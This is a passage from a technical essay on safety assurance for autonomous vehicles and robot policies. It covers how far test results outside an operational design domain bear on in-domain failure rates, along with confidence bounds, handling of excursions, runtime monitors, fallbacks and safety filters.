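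The wet junction gets zero weight because the claim applies only while the vehicle is inside its domain. The vehicle may still meet water, so the risk of leaving the domain needs a separate calculation. The weight also depends on how the maker defined the domain. If the definition includes a puddle on an otherwise dry street, tests in shallow water get a small positive weight and are ordinary in-domain evidence.

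Wet results can still matter indirectly, if knowing how often a policy fails in water changes what one should expect of it on dry roads. Bayes' rule shows where this would happen. Write q for the unknown dry failure rate:

P(q | all results) ∝ P(q) × P(dry results | q) × P(wet results | q)

The wet results appear only in the last factor. If a policy's failure rate in water is independent of its failure rate on dry roads, that factor is the same for every q and cancels out. Anyone who wants to use the wet results therefore has to explain why the factor varies with q.

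People look for grounds to infer failure rates inside the domain from results outside it because tests outside the domain produce failures sooner. A vehicle that fails at one dry junction in 10,000 will probably get through weeks of testing without a failure, while ten runs on a flooded track take an afternoon and may produce six failures.

### Safe in worse conditions, so safe in milder ones

Engineers sometimes load a new bridge beyond its rated weight. If it carries 150 tonnes, they conclude that it will carry 100. By the same reasoning, a maker could test the delivery vehicle in water and claim that it is at least as safe on dry roads.

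The argument assumes that the conditions can be ordered by difficulty and that the failure rate never falls as difficulty rises. Both assumptions hold for a bridge, because a heavier load puts more stress on the structure and steel does not break sooner under less stress. If both held for the vehicle, 300 wet runs without a failure would put an upper limit of about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, on the failure rate in the wet and therefore also in the dry.

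Even then, the argument would apply only to a policy that passed the harder test. A policy that fails in water may be safe on dry roads, just as a bridge that collapses under 150 tonnes may be sound at 100. The argument could help the maker of a policy that stopped at the flooded junction, but it gives the safety team no reason to worry about how a policy that didn't stop there would behave inside the domain.

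For software, the second premise is doubtful. In 1990, Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan pointed out that engineers cannot assume safety-critical software behaves continuously, because a small change in input can send a program down a different branch of the code. Suppose the delivery vehicle has a wet-road mode that limits it to 20 km/h whenever the wipers are on. It might pass every wet test at that speed and then fail on a dry road at 40 km/h. Most neural networks are continuous functions, but their outputs can change very steeply, and the final choice between braking and not braking is still discontinuous.

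The argument is safer for parts of the vehicle whose performance depends only on simple physics, such as the brakes. Full braking from 40 km/h stops the vehicle in about 12.6 m on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, and in about 7.9 m on a dry road with a coefficient of 0.8. Testing the brakes on a wet road therefore supports a claim about how they perform on a dry one. But the policy controls when the brakes are applied, and it may brake early when it detects reflections and late when it doesn't.

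Robot experiments show that the second premise can hold on average but fail in individual cases. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 policies for robot arms on 8,000 pairs of simulated runs. Both runs in a pair use the same actions up to a certain moment, when the scene changes in one of them. For example, the target moves, the camera shifts or an obstacle appears. Every policy's success rate was 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points lower in the runs where the scene changed.

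MolmoAct2, the policy with the best success rate after a change to the scene, solved 5,091 cases both with and without the change, 1,336 only without it, and 264 only with it. It therefore failed in the undisturbed scene on 4.9 per cent of the 5,355 cases it solved in the disturbed one. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since almost any change can make a borderline attempt succeed or fail. Still, exceptions at a rate of 5 per cent would ruin an argument for a failure rate of 0.01 per cent.

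A clearer counterexample comes from GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, a method for testing policies whose internal workings the buyer can't see. They trained policies for simulated robots with four reinforcement-learning algorithms, added noise to the sensor readings and the actions, and ran each policy 10,000 times at every combination of noise levels. A run counts as unsafe if the robot's accumulated safety cost exceeds a fixed budget. These are the results for a simulated car trained with the algorithm PPO:

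| Sensor noise | Unsafe runs | Runs that failed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 14.6% | 70.1% |
| 0.10 | 13.8% | 80.7% |

Anyone relying on the harder-test argument would have concluded that the car is unsafe in at most about 14 per cent of noise-free runs, but the actual figure was 19.5 per cent. With 10,000 runs per row, chance can't explain the difference. The car may have been unsafe less often with noise because it couldn't find its way and so met fewer hazards. Task failures did increase with noise, so the argument would have worked for them. Under PPO-Lagrangian, the version of PPO that penalises unsafe behaviour, the share of unsafe runs also rose with noise, from 3.7 to 20.4 per cent.

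The first premise also has problems, because people's intuitions about difficulty are unreliable for robots. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), another robot benchmark, reports a score of 6.3 per cent for one type of camera change in a static test and 60.8 per cent for camera changes during a run. Camera changes therefore have no single level of difficulty. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a policy performed much worse at one table height than at another, although both had the same number of training demonstrations.

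To learn the pattern instead of assuming it, the same researchers fitted a statistical model to test results for different object positions, camera viewpoints and table heights. The model predicted the policy's performance accurately both inside and outside the training conditions. This approach replaces the assumed order with the assumption that the model can capture how performance varies. An assessor can check that assumption against further tests, including tests inside the domain, but a few dozen runs at each setting cannot reveal a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

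### Better outside, better inside

A second argument is based on comparing policies. If policies that do well outside the domain usually also do well inside it, a policy's poor result in water might suggest that it fails more often on dry roads than other policies do.

Image classifiers often show this pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, after converting each accuracy to the matching position on a bell curve (50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2). On this scale the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.6 per cent of the variation for 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version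 of the same dataset, and 98.4 per cent for models tested on satellite images from later years. Models stayed on the line when their size, training time or amount of training data changed, although their position along it shifted.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, the most striking of which was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which a model has to detect tumours. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on images from the hospitals used in training ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent on images from a new hospital.

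Models that do better inside the domain can even do worse outside it. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random seeds and retrained the last layer of each many times, varying the seed and the length of training. For nearly all ten networks, versions that scored higher on the hospitals used in training tended to score lower on a new hospital. The effect was small at first but became obvious with a training method that pushes models to rely on different features. The researchers also found inverse relationships, to some extent, in four of five other datasets.

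They also explain how earlier studies could have missed this. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for the same length of time, the downward trend disappeared. They describe five patterns that a plot of many models can show. The last column of the table below adds what each pattern would mean for someone who knows only that a model scored badly outside the domain.

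| Pattern | Proposed cause | What a bad outside score implies about the inside score |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise together | A mild change in conditions | Probably lower too |
| Same score inside, different scores outside | Underspecification | Nothing |
| All models score badly outside | A severe change in conditions | Nothing |
| No clear trend | Underspecification, with more varied scores inside | Very little |
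| One score rises as the other falls | Training rewards features that mislead outside | Possibly higher |

The maker of the delivery vehicle has two policies with the same record in dry conditions but different records in wet conditions. This result most resembles the pattern in the second row, but two policies are too few to establish any of these patterns.

Recent tests of robot policies give mixed results. Across the 14 policies in *LIBERO-MAX*, the correlation between success in the undisturbed scene and success after a change is 0.97. It is still 0.96 without the two weakest policies, so they alone don't explain it. Part of the correlation comes from the test design, because the two runs in each pair share a task and opening actions. Policies with similar scores in the undisturbed scene could still differ after a change. DM0.5 and π0.5 both solved about 80 per cent of cases in the undisturbed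 scene, but 62.1 and 65.7 per cent respectively after a change.

In other comparisons, the policies' ranking changes. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, FastWAM scores 97.8 per cent to π0.5's 93.3 per cent under normal conditions, but 70.1 per cent to π0.5's 73.8 per cent when conditions change during a run. In *RoboColosseum* (2026), the policy G0.5 ranked second in open-ended tests with one type of robot and fifth after each policy was trained further for specific tasks. That comparison covers only five policies, and the two sets of tests also used different tasks and scoring. *EBench* (2026) measured the share of its success rate that each robot policy kept on held-out tests. One kept 91 per cent and two others kept 83 per cent, so no single factor would convert unfamiliar scores into familiar ones.

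The direction of the relationship can depend on what counts as a failure. GS and colleagues count a run as failed if the robot misses its goal, exceeds its safety budget, or both. These are their results for a robot that has to reach a target, without noise and with sensor noise of 0.10. TRPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, also has a Lagrangian version.

| Policy | Failed, no noise | Failed, noise | Unsafe, no noise | Unsafe, noise |
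|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.9% | 67.4% | 2.1% | 15.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.8% | 78.6% | 2.0% | 16.6% |
| PPO | 10.6% | 45.8% | 10.6% | 23.2% |
| TRPO | 12.3% | 37.6% | 12.3% | 22.6% |

The two policies with the lowest failure rates without noise had the highest failure rates with noise. But they had fewer unsafe runs than the other policies in both conditions. Most of their extra failures with noise were runs in which the robot never reached the target. The researchers trained each algorithm only once, so retrained policies might rank differently.

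Even a strong correlation between outside and inside scores would be of limited use for rare failures. Miller and colleagues' models mostly made errors often enough to count easily, whereas a safety claim may concern one failure in 10,000. Suppose an assessor could predict a policy's inside score from its outside score to within 0.2 on the bell-curve scale, so that the points on a plot lay close to a line. At a predicted accuracy of 95 per cent, the error rate could be anywhere from 3.3 to 7.4 per cent. At 99.99 per cent, it could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.022 per cent, a factor of almost five, and nobody has checked that the line continues that far.

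### A shortcut that also matters on dry roads

The safety team's best argument is that the policy that drove through the flooded junction may have learned to stop for painted lines rather than for crossing traffic. If so, it might also drive through a dry junction where the paint has worn away. The wet test would then have exposed a fault that exists inside the domain but rarely causes a failure there.

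Such faults do occur. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that models that rely on shortcuts such as image backgrounds can have high average accuracy and still perform unacceptably on particular groups of cases.

But a shortcut can also improve the overall score inside the domain. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment on recognising buses and trucks. When the researchers strengthened the link between colour and vehicle type from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2 per cent on data with that link and fell by 21 per cent on data without it.

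A toy example in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) helps to reconcile the two findings. A model sorts objects into two classes using their shape and colour. Shape alone gives the right answer about 85 per cent of the time. Colour matches the class in 98 per cent of training cases but only 2 per cent of cases in the outside test. An ordinary model learns to rely on colour, so its accuracy approaches 99 per cent in training and falls to 14 per cent outside. A model that uses only shape scores about 85 per cent in both.

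On average, the colour model does far better than the shape model inside the domain, even though it fails outside it. But if the colour model is nearly always right when colour matches, its outside score of 14 per cent means it is right only about 12 per cent of the time when colour misleads. Colour also misleads in 2 per cent of the training conditions, and in those cases the colour model fails about 88 per cent of the time and the shape model about 15 per cent.

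A shortcut therefore adds roughly this much to the in-domain failure rate:

added failures = share of in-domain cases where the cue misleads × failure rate in those cases

For the colour model, this is 0.02 × 0.88, or about 1.8 per cent. A test outside the domain helps to estimate the 0.88 but not the 0.02. Suppose the delivery vehicle drives through 60 per cent of junctions that have no visible line. If one dry junction in 1,000 has lost its line, the shortcut adds 0.06 percentage points to the failure rate at junctions. If the domain includes only junctions with intact lines, and someone maintains those lines, the shortcut adds nothing.

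The engineer can also measure the second number inside the domain, by covering the line on a dry track. This takes few runs because worn lines are rare. If the vehicle stops correctly in 300 runs out of 300, its failure rate at such junctions is probably below 1 per cent. Worn lines, at one junction in 1,000, then add at most about 0.001 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If the vehicle fails in most of the runs, the team has found an in-domain fault and no longer needs the wet result as evidence.

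This only works for a shortcut someone has thought of. The flooded track changed the reflections, the grip and the visible kerb as well as the paint, so the true cause may be one that nobody tries on the dry track.

### Two hypotheses about one policy

When the team doesn't know the cause, it can still work out how much a wet failure should change its estimate of the dry failure rate. Suppose that it considers only two possibilities, and thinks them equally likely before any tests:

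| Hypothesis | Failure rate on dry roads | Failure rate in water |
|---|---|---|
| R: the policy is robust | 0.01% | 5% |
| S: the policy relies on a shortcut | 0.1% | 60% |

The vehicle first completes 3,000 dry runs without a failure. The probability of this is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 74 per cent, under R and 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 5 per cent, under S. The probability of S therefore falls from 50 to 6.3 per cent. The expected dry failure rate is now

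0.937 × 0.01% + 0.063 × 0.1% ≈ 0.016%

The engineer then floods the track and the vehicle fails in six runs out of ten. This result is far more likely under S:

(0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴) / (0.05⁶ × 0.95⁴) ≈ 94,000

S becomes almost certain, and the expected dry failure rate rises more than sixfold, to about 0.1 per cent. The ten wet runs outweigh the 3,000 dry runs because the dry runs favoured R by only 15 to 1.

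The calculation is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption, in the table's first row of numbers for S, that a policy with a shortcut fails ten times as often on dry roads as one without. If S also has a dry failure rate of 0.01 per cent, the wet runs leave the expected rate unchanged at 0.01 per cent.

A more realistic list would include two kinds of policy that fail in water, those that are also worse on dry roads and those with a problem that only water triggers. The CoinRun policy resembles the second kind, because its tendency to run to the right did not hurt its performance while the coin was always at the right-hand end.

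Let r be the share of policies failing in water at S's rate that also have the higher dry failure rate, judged before any tests. After the same 3,000 dry runs and ten wet ones, the expected dry failure rate is:

| r | Expected failure rate on dry roads |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% |
| 10% | 0.011% |
| 50% | 0.016% |
| 90% | 0.044% |
| 100% | 0.100% |

The original example implicitly used r = 100 per cent. If r is 50 per cent, the wet failures hardly matter, because the failure-free dry runs have already made the worse kind of policy unlikely. Estimating r from data would require many policies that fail in water, each with enough dry testing to distinguish a failure rate of 0.01 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. None of the robot and driving comparisons has nearly that much data.

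More dry runs would show whether the list of hypotheses is too short. If R and S were the only options, about 9,700 further dry runs without a failure would make them equally likely again. But the probability of such a long clean record is only 0.006 per cent under S, and the probability of six failures in ten wet runs is about three in a million under R. An assessor who saw both results should conclude that neither hypothesis is right and that the policy probably has a fault that only shows in water.

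### Counting failures inside the domain

The direct alternative is to test on dry roads and calculate how high the failure rate could be. If the vehicle completes N independent runs without a failure, the upper limit q at confidence 1 − α satisfies

(1 − q)^N = α

For 95 per cent confidence, q is close to 3/N. After 3,000 runs without a failure, it is about 0.1 per cent, meaning that a vehicle with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a record. This is much higher than the 0.016 per cent that the two-hypothesis calculation gave for the same runs. That figure was an average, and it assumed that the rate was either 0.01 or 0.1 per cent.

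The nuclear industry uses this method. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, mention that the computer-based protection system of the Sizewell B power station in Britain went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of no more than one failure in 1,000. Showing that failures are rarer takes more runs. At 95 per cent confidence, the delivery vehicle would need about 30,000 failure-free runs to support a limit of one in 10,000, and about 30 million to support a limit of one in ten million.

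Bishop and Povyakalo list the assumptions that the safety standard IEC 61508 attaches to it:

- the tests follow the same distribution as actual use;
- the runs are independent of one another;
- the testers detect every failure;
- there are more than 100 runs;
- none of them fails.

A reactor protection system fits these assumptions unusually well. Its operators normally reset it after each shutdown, so it always starts from the same state, and the right response to each simulated emergency is to shut down the reactor. If a test fails, the engineers have to correct the software and restart the count. Retraining a learned policy would also restart the count.

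Independence is harder to justify on the road. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, suggest that one could treat each trip as a single trial with the same probability of a mishap. But if the 3,000 dry runs consist of 100 passes through each of 30 junctions, they provide little evidence about a fault that depends on the junction's layout. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation and derive a conservative limit from a test record without failures.

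When some runs do fail, assessors can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which GS and colleagues apply in *CORE-RL*. It is the highest failure rate at which so few failures would still be reasonably likely. They want 90 per cent confidence that all nine of a policy's bounds hold at once, so they divide the permitted 10 per cent chance of error equally among the nine noise settings. The policy passes at a setting if the bound is no more than 5 per cent. Without noise, TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 2.87 per cent of runs with the target-seeking robot, and it passed because the bound was 3.28 per cent. With the simulated car it failed in 4.60 per cent of runs, but the bound was 5.10 per cent, so it did not pass.

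GS and colleagues define the policy's operational design domain as the set of settings that pass. This differs from the usual meaning because nobody declares the domain in advance. Testers have measured every setting in it, so they don't need to infer performance at one setting from results at another. The gaps between tested settings remain a problem. The target-seeking robot passed without sensor noise and failed in 38.9 per cent of runs at a noise level of 0.05. Its failure rate must cross 5 per cent somewhere between the two, but the tests don't show where. To claim anything about a noise level of 0.02, an assessor would again have to assume that performance changes smoothly.

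Bishop and Povyakalo's own contribution concerns the first assumption on the list. They calculate what happens to the limit when the mix of conditions in use differs from the mix in the tests. They sort demands into classes that don't overlap. Class i has nᵢ clean tests and makes up a share pᵢ of actual use. The record of no failures limits the unknown failure rates to combinations that satisfy, to a close approximation,

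q₁n₁ + q₂n₂ + … + q_m n_m ≤ ln(1/α)

The worst case is the combination that makes the overall rate Q as large as possible. It puts all the failures in the class with the most use per test, which gives the limit

Q ≤ max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

The example has 3,000 clean tests in five classes. The last column shows what happens if class 3 is much more common than the testers expected.

| Class | Clean tests | Share of tests | Share in use |
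|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% |

If use matches the tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With the shares in the last column, it rises to about 4 per cent, because six runs without a failure are weak evidence about a class that now makes up a tenth of all use. The simple formula gives 5.1 per cent, but it overstates the risk when a class has very few tests. Adding 300 tests to every class would keep the limit at 0.1 per cent, provided that no class's share of use grew by more than 10 percentage points.

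For the delivery vehicle, class 3 might be gravel. If gravel makes up 0.2 per cent of dry driving and nobody has tested it, the vehicle might fail on it every time, which raises the limit on the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. A sixth class for flooded junctions would have a share of zero, so 10,000 perfect wet runs would not change the limit. The remaining assumptions still apply, and the shares are guesses until the vehicle has been in service. A maker who expects dry-road conditions to vary between towns needs extra tests in the rarer conditions before the first delivery.

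## Leaving the domain in operation: total risk, detection and fallback

The calculations so far have given flooded junctions no weight, because the claim covers only dry roads. Once the delivery vehicle is in service, though, some of its trips will end in heavy rain. How it responds to flooding will then affect the number of accidents, even if that response is unrelated to how it drives on dry roads.

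An excursion is a period in which a system keeps operating autonomously outside its design domain. Out-of-domain tests are directly relevant to safety during an excursion because they measure behaviour that other road users will encounter.

### How a system gets outside

Hawkins and colleagues give six reasons for excursions:

- the surroundings change without warning, as when a flash flood covers the road;
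- the system fails to recognise the boundary of its domain;
- the boundary is vague or has moved;
- the system recognises the boundary too late;
- the system recognises the boundary but cannot hand over control, so continuing is the safest option left;
- the switch out of autonomous mode takes too long, which can mean seconds or even minutes.

Better engineering can reduce most of these. The third is the hardest to resolve in writing. One of their examples is a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow. On a cold day the rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and the robot has no clear point at which to stop.

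They describe a system's position with four states:

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Operating autonomously | State 1 | State 2 |
| Not operating autonomously | State 3 | State 4 |

An excursion is time spent in state 2. The vehicle normally enters state 2 from state 1, by driving into water. It should never enter from state 3 or 4, as it would if, for instance, the autonomous mode switched itself back on while a remote operator was steering the vehicle through a flooded street. The excursion ends when the vehicle returns to a dry road (state 1) or gives up autonomous control (state 3 or 4).

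Stage 7 of the guidance sets out six activities for dealing with excursions. In the first, the team describes the conditions outside the domain and works out which could be hazardous. For example, a drone that loses contact with its base after a storm blows it out to sea may need to do something other than land. The flooded-track tests are part of this activity.

In the second activity, the team shows that the system recognises the boundary. Sensors often can't measure the boundary itself, so engineers use a substitute. A car with a limit on rainfall might treat the fast wiper setting as the limit, which is acceptable if the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the real limit. A drone permitted to fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might turn back when the measured wind reaches 12 km/h, to allow for slow or noisy readings. The team has to consider how the system approaches and crosses the boundary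 in both directions, and what happens if it reacts too early, too late or by mistake. Readings near the boundary may also switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside", in which case it may be better for the system to treat itself as outside for a minimum time.

The third activity is to examine the transitions between the four states. For example, a ship that can steer itself only in wide channels may repeatedly hand control to its crew as the channel narrows and widens, and the crew may not always be ready.

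The fourth activity defines a minimum-risk strategy, the response that keeps risk lowest once the system is outside its domain. A submersible that has sunk too deep can return to its domain by rising, but a car has no control over the rain that puts it outside. Handing control to a person is often less useful than it sounds. Hawkins and colleagues mention experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. At 40 km/h, the delivery vehicle would travel almost 390 m in that time. People who seldom take over also lose practice, and they usually have to take over in difficult conditions.

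In the fifth activity, the team verifies that the system carries out the strategy, and in the sixth, the team assembles the evidence into an argument.

### Adding the two risks together

Suppose a share q of the junctions that the delivery vehicle crosses in a year are outside its domain. Weighting each failure rate by its share of use, as for the different dry-road conditions, gives

total failure rate = (1 − q) × inside failure rate + q × outside failure rate

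*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) applies this formula to a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. A dangerous failure occurs when the component misses a stop sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong. The target is a failure probability of at most 0.002, with 99.99 per cent confidence. If the car never left Germany and the signs never changed, a test on 100,000 pictures of stop signs would support the target if the component missed fewer than 149.

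In practice a car may cross into France, or Germany may introduce a new sign. Kläs and colleagues assume that q is 0.0005. They set the outside failure rate to 1, because there are infinitely many possible inputs outside the domain and nobody can draw a representative sample of them. The permitted inside failure rate is then

(0.002 − 0.0005 × 1) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015

One use in 2,000 therefore takes up a quarter of the permitted risk. Statistics alone usually aren't enough to estimate q either. Kläs and colleagues estimate it from records of where vehicles have driven and how often signs have changed, and from the judgement of experts, who should be pessimistic. They also let q grow with time, because conditions gradually change from those the designers knew. If q reached 0.002, even a component that never failed inside its domain would miss the target.

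For the delivery vehicle, 3,000 dry runs without a failure gave an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the inside failure rate. Suppose that 0.2 per cent of its junctions are outside the domain:

| Outside failure rate | Contribution from inside | Contribution from outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| 80% | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| 100% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.30% |

Two policies with the same record in dry conditions can therefore differ by a factor of two in total risk. If the regulator allows a total risk of 0.2 per cent, a policy that fails in 10 per cent of cases outside its domain can handle about 1 per cent of its junctions there, but one that fails in 80 per cent can handle only about 0.125 per cent.

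The formula treats all failures as equally harmful. If wet crashes tend to be more severe than dry ones, the maker has to give them extra weight.

### When a measured rate can replace 1

Setting the outside rate to 1 is safe, but it gives the maker no credit for a policy that slows down in water. The argument for it is that nobody can sample everything outside the domain. But a maker may be able to sample one part of the outside if it can define that part and say how often the vehicle will encounter it.

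Suppose weather and drainage records show that three quarters of excursions will be into water up to 4 mm deep. The vehicle then completes 30 runs in such water without a failure, which puts an upper limit of about 10 per cent on its failure rate there. Everything else outside the domain keeps a rate of 1. The total is

0.10% + 0.15% × 0.1 + 0.05% × 1 ≈ 0.16%

This is a large improvement on 0.30 per cent, and it took an afternoon. The inside limit needed 3,000 runs, but a rough outside limit is enough because the formula multiplies it by a small share. Further wet runs would hardly help, because even with a failure rate of zero in shallow water, untested conditions would keep the total at 0.15 per cent.

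The substitution depends on how the engineer ran the tests. The vehicle has to arrive from a dry road at its normal speed, as it would in an excursion, instead of starting in the water. The mix of water depths in the tests has to match the streets; otherwise, the engineer should use the worst depth. The 10 per cent must be an upper limit, not the observed rate. Ten runs without a failure, for example, would only support a limit of 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If both limits have 95 per cent confidence, the chance that both hold may be as low as 90 per cent.

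### Taking credit for a warning

The maker will probably want the vehicle to detect the water and stop. This takes a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether conditions or behaviour have left set limits, and a fallback, the behaviour that takes over when the policy can no longer be relied on. Ward and colleagues' drone, which switched to path optimization in unfamiliar caves, had both. The outside failure rate then has two parts:

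outside failure rate = d × g + (1 − d) × u

Here d is the share of excursions that the monitor detects in time, g is the failure rate of the fallback, and u is the failure rate of the policy if it continues operating.

Kläs and colleagues take credit for detection only where someone can estimate d. In their example, half of the out-of-domain cases occur because the car has left Germany, and a GPS check detects 99 per cent of those, so d is 0.495. This cuts the outside contribution from 0.0005 to about 0.00025 and raises the permitted inside failure rate from 0.0015 to about 0.00175. A second monitor, which catches at least 30 per cent of the component's errors inside Germany, raises the permitted rate to 0.0025. The calculation covers only the component, so it counts every warning as a success. For a whole vehicle, the maker would also need a value for g.

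Kläs and colleagues recommend general detectors of unfamiliar input as a last line of defence, but they don't give them the same credit. Engineers can measure how often such a detector raises false alarms, because they have plenty of data from inside the domain. They can't measure what share of all possible excursions it would detect, for the same reason that they can't measure the general failure rate outside the domain.

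### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

A detector that reliably recognises unfamiliar conditions may still do little for safety. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 attempts. They then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 attempts with each change. They counted an attempt as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm.

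Of the three detectors tested, PEDM was the most successful overall. It predicts what should happen after each action and reacts when the prediction is wrong. In the table, a separation score of 0.5 means it does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates normal from disturbed moments perfectly.

| Change | Task completed | Dangerous drops | Preventable drops | Separation score | Drops detected in time |
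|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 14 | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% |
| Heavier box | 82 | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% |
| Sphere | 56 | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% |

To find the preventable drops, the researchers replayed each dangerous attempt and activated the fallback earlier and earlier until the drop no longer happened. The fallback kept the robot still. On average, it had to start between 10 and 20 time steps before the drop, depending on the change.

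With the moving box, the detector separated normal from disturbed moments almost perfectly but gave a timely warning before only 29 per cent of the drops. This was partly because the fallback could not have prevented 41 of the 68 drops, however early it started. Over all five changes, a perfect detector would have prevented 151 of the 198 drops, and PEDM gave a timely warning for about 122. A better fallback might have prevented more.

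The detectors also raised alarms in most cases that needed none, 81 per cent for PEDM and slightly more for the other two. The policy could often move the heavier box safely, and a detector that responds to unfamiliarity cannot distinguish those attempts from the dangerous ones. On the road, an unnecessary stop has its own risks. A monitor that checks ten times a second and wrongly reacts to 1 per cent of normal readings would raise about six false alarms a minute. Hodge and colleagues point out that a blurred camera or a loose sensor mounting can also make inputs unfamiliar, so an alarm on a dry road may mean that the vehicle needs repair.

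### Early warnings and reliable warnings

Some changes are also much harder to detect than others. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a policy lands a spacecraft. Each fault began a third of the way through the run. The benchmark compares every later score with the score at the same moment in a matching run without the fault, because some detectors' scores rise towards the end of any run. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart, had a separation score of 0.90 by the usual method and 0.54 after this correction.

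The best detector for each fault scored 0.999 for noisy sensors, 0.998 for missing readings and 0.927 for a constant change in how the craft moves. The best score for late readings was only 0.697, because each delayed reading looks normal by itself. The hardest fault to detect, with a best score of 0.636, changed the craft's movement only when the main engine fired. A thin film of water could cause a similar problem for the delivery vehicle, since the loss of grip may not be apparent until the vehicle brakes.

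The benchmark used one trained policy and 20 runs per fault. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) extended it to 15 detectors and six simulated tasks, with ten trained policies per task. The usual scoring made eight of the 15 detectors appear to detect a fault in runs that had none. The best detector reached an average separation score of 0.958 across four kinds of fault, but to flag 95 per cent of the faulty moments, it would also have to flag about one in eight normal moments.

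Part of that score came from averaging the last 20 readings, which reduces noise but delays the warning. Suppose standing water begins 20 m before a stop line and the delivery vehicle arrives at 40 km/h. It needs 12.6 m to stop on a wet road, so the monitor has 7.4 m, or about 0.67 seconds, to react. At ten readings a second, a 20-reading average covers two seconds. By the time the vehicle has to start braking, only a third of those readings come from the wet road.

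### Sixty laps with each filter

A maker can limit what the policy is allowed to do instead of switching it off. A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and changes any that would leave too little room to avoid an accident. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues added similar rule-based guards to a driving model. The filter's guarantee holds only while its assumptions, for example about grip, are true.

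In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) tested such filters on small simulated racing cars. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy that steers from two successive laser scans. They trained it on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners and tested it on three harder tracks, with corners of up to 135 degrees and some right turns.

At each moment the filter calculates how much clearance h the car would keep if it braked to a stop with the wheels straight, fully left or fully right, and uses the best of the three. It then allows only actions that satisfy

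h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

A car with 1 m of clearance must keep at least 0.92 m after the next step if γ = 0.08, but only 0.45 m if γ = 0.55. The low value gives a conservative filter and the high value a permissive one.

The third filter moves γ between these two values according to the policy's confidence. It estimates confidence with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce familiar laser scans and makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones. A larger error means lower confidence and makes the filter more conservative.

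The filters assume a friction coefficient of 1.05, so the researchers treat this as the inside of the domain. To go outside it, they lowered the friction to 0.6 without informing the filter. Each method drove 60 laps in each condition:

| Friction | Method | Completed | Timed out | Crashed | Average lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 (inside) | No filter | 15 | 0 | 45 | 23.6 s |
| 1.05 (inside) | Conservative | 60 | 0 | 0 | 31.4 s |
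| 1.05 (inside) | Permissive | 60 | 0 | 0 | 30.4 s |
| 1.05 (inside) | Confidence-modulated | 60 | 0 | 0 | 30.2 s |
| 0.6 (outside) | No filter | 0 | 0 | 60 | – |
| 0.6 (outside) | Conservative | 60 | 0 | 0 | 31.3 s |
| 0.6 (outside) | Permissive | 48 | 2 | 10 | 31.9 s |
| 0.6 (outside) | Confidence-modulated | 60 | 0 | 0 | 30.8 s |

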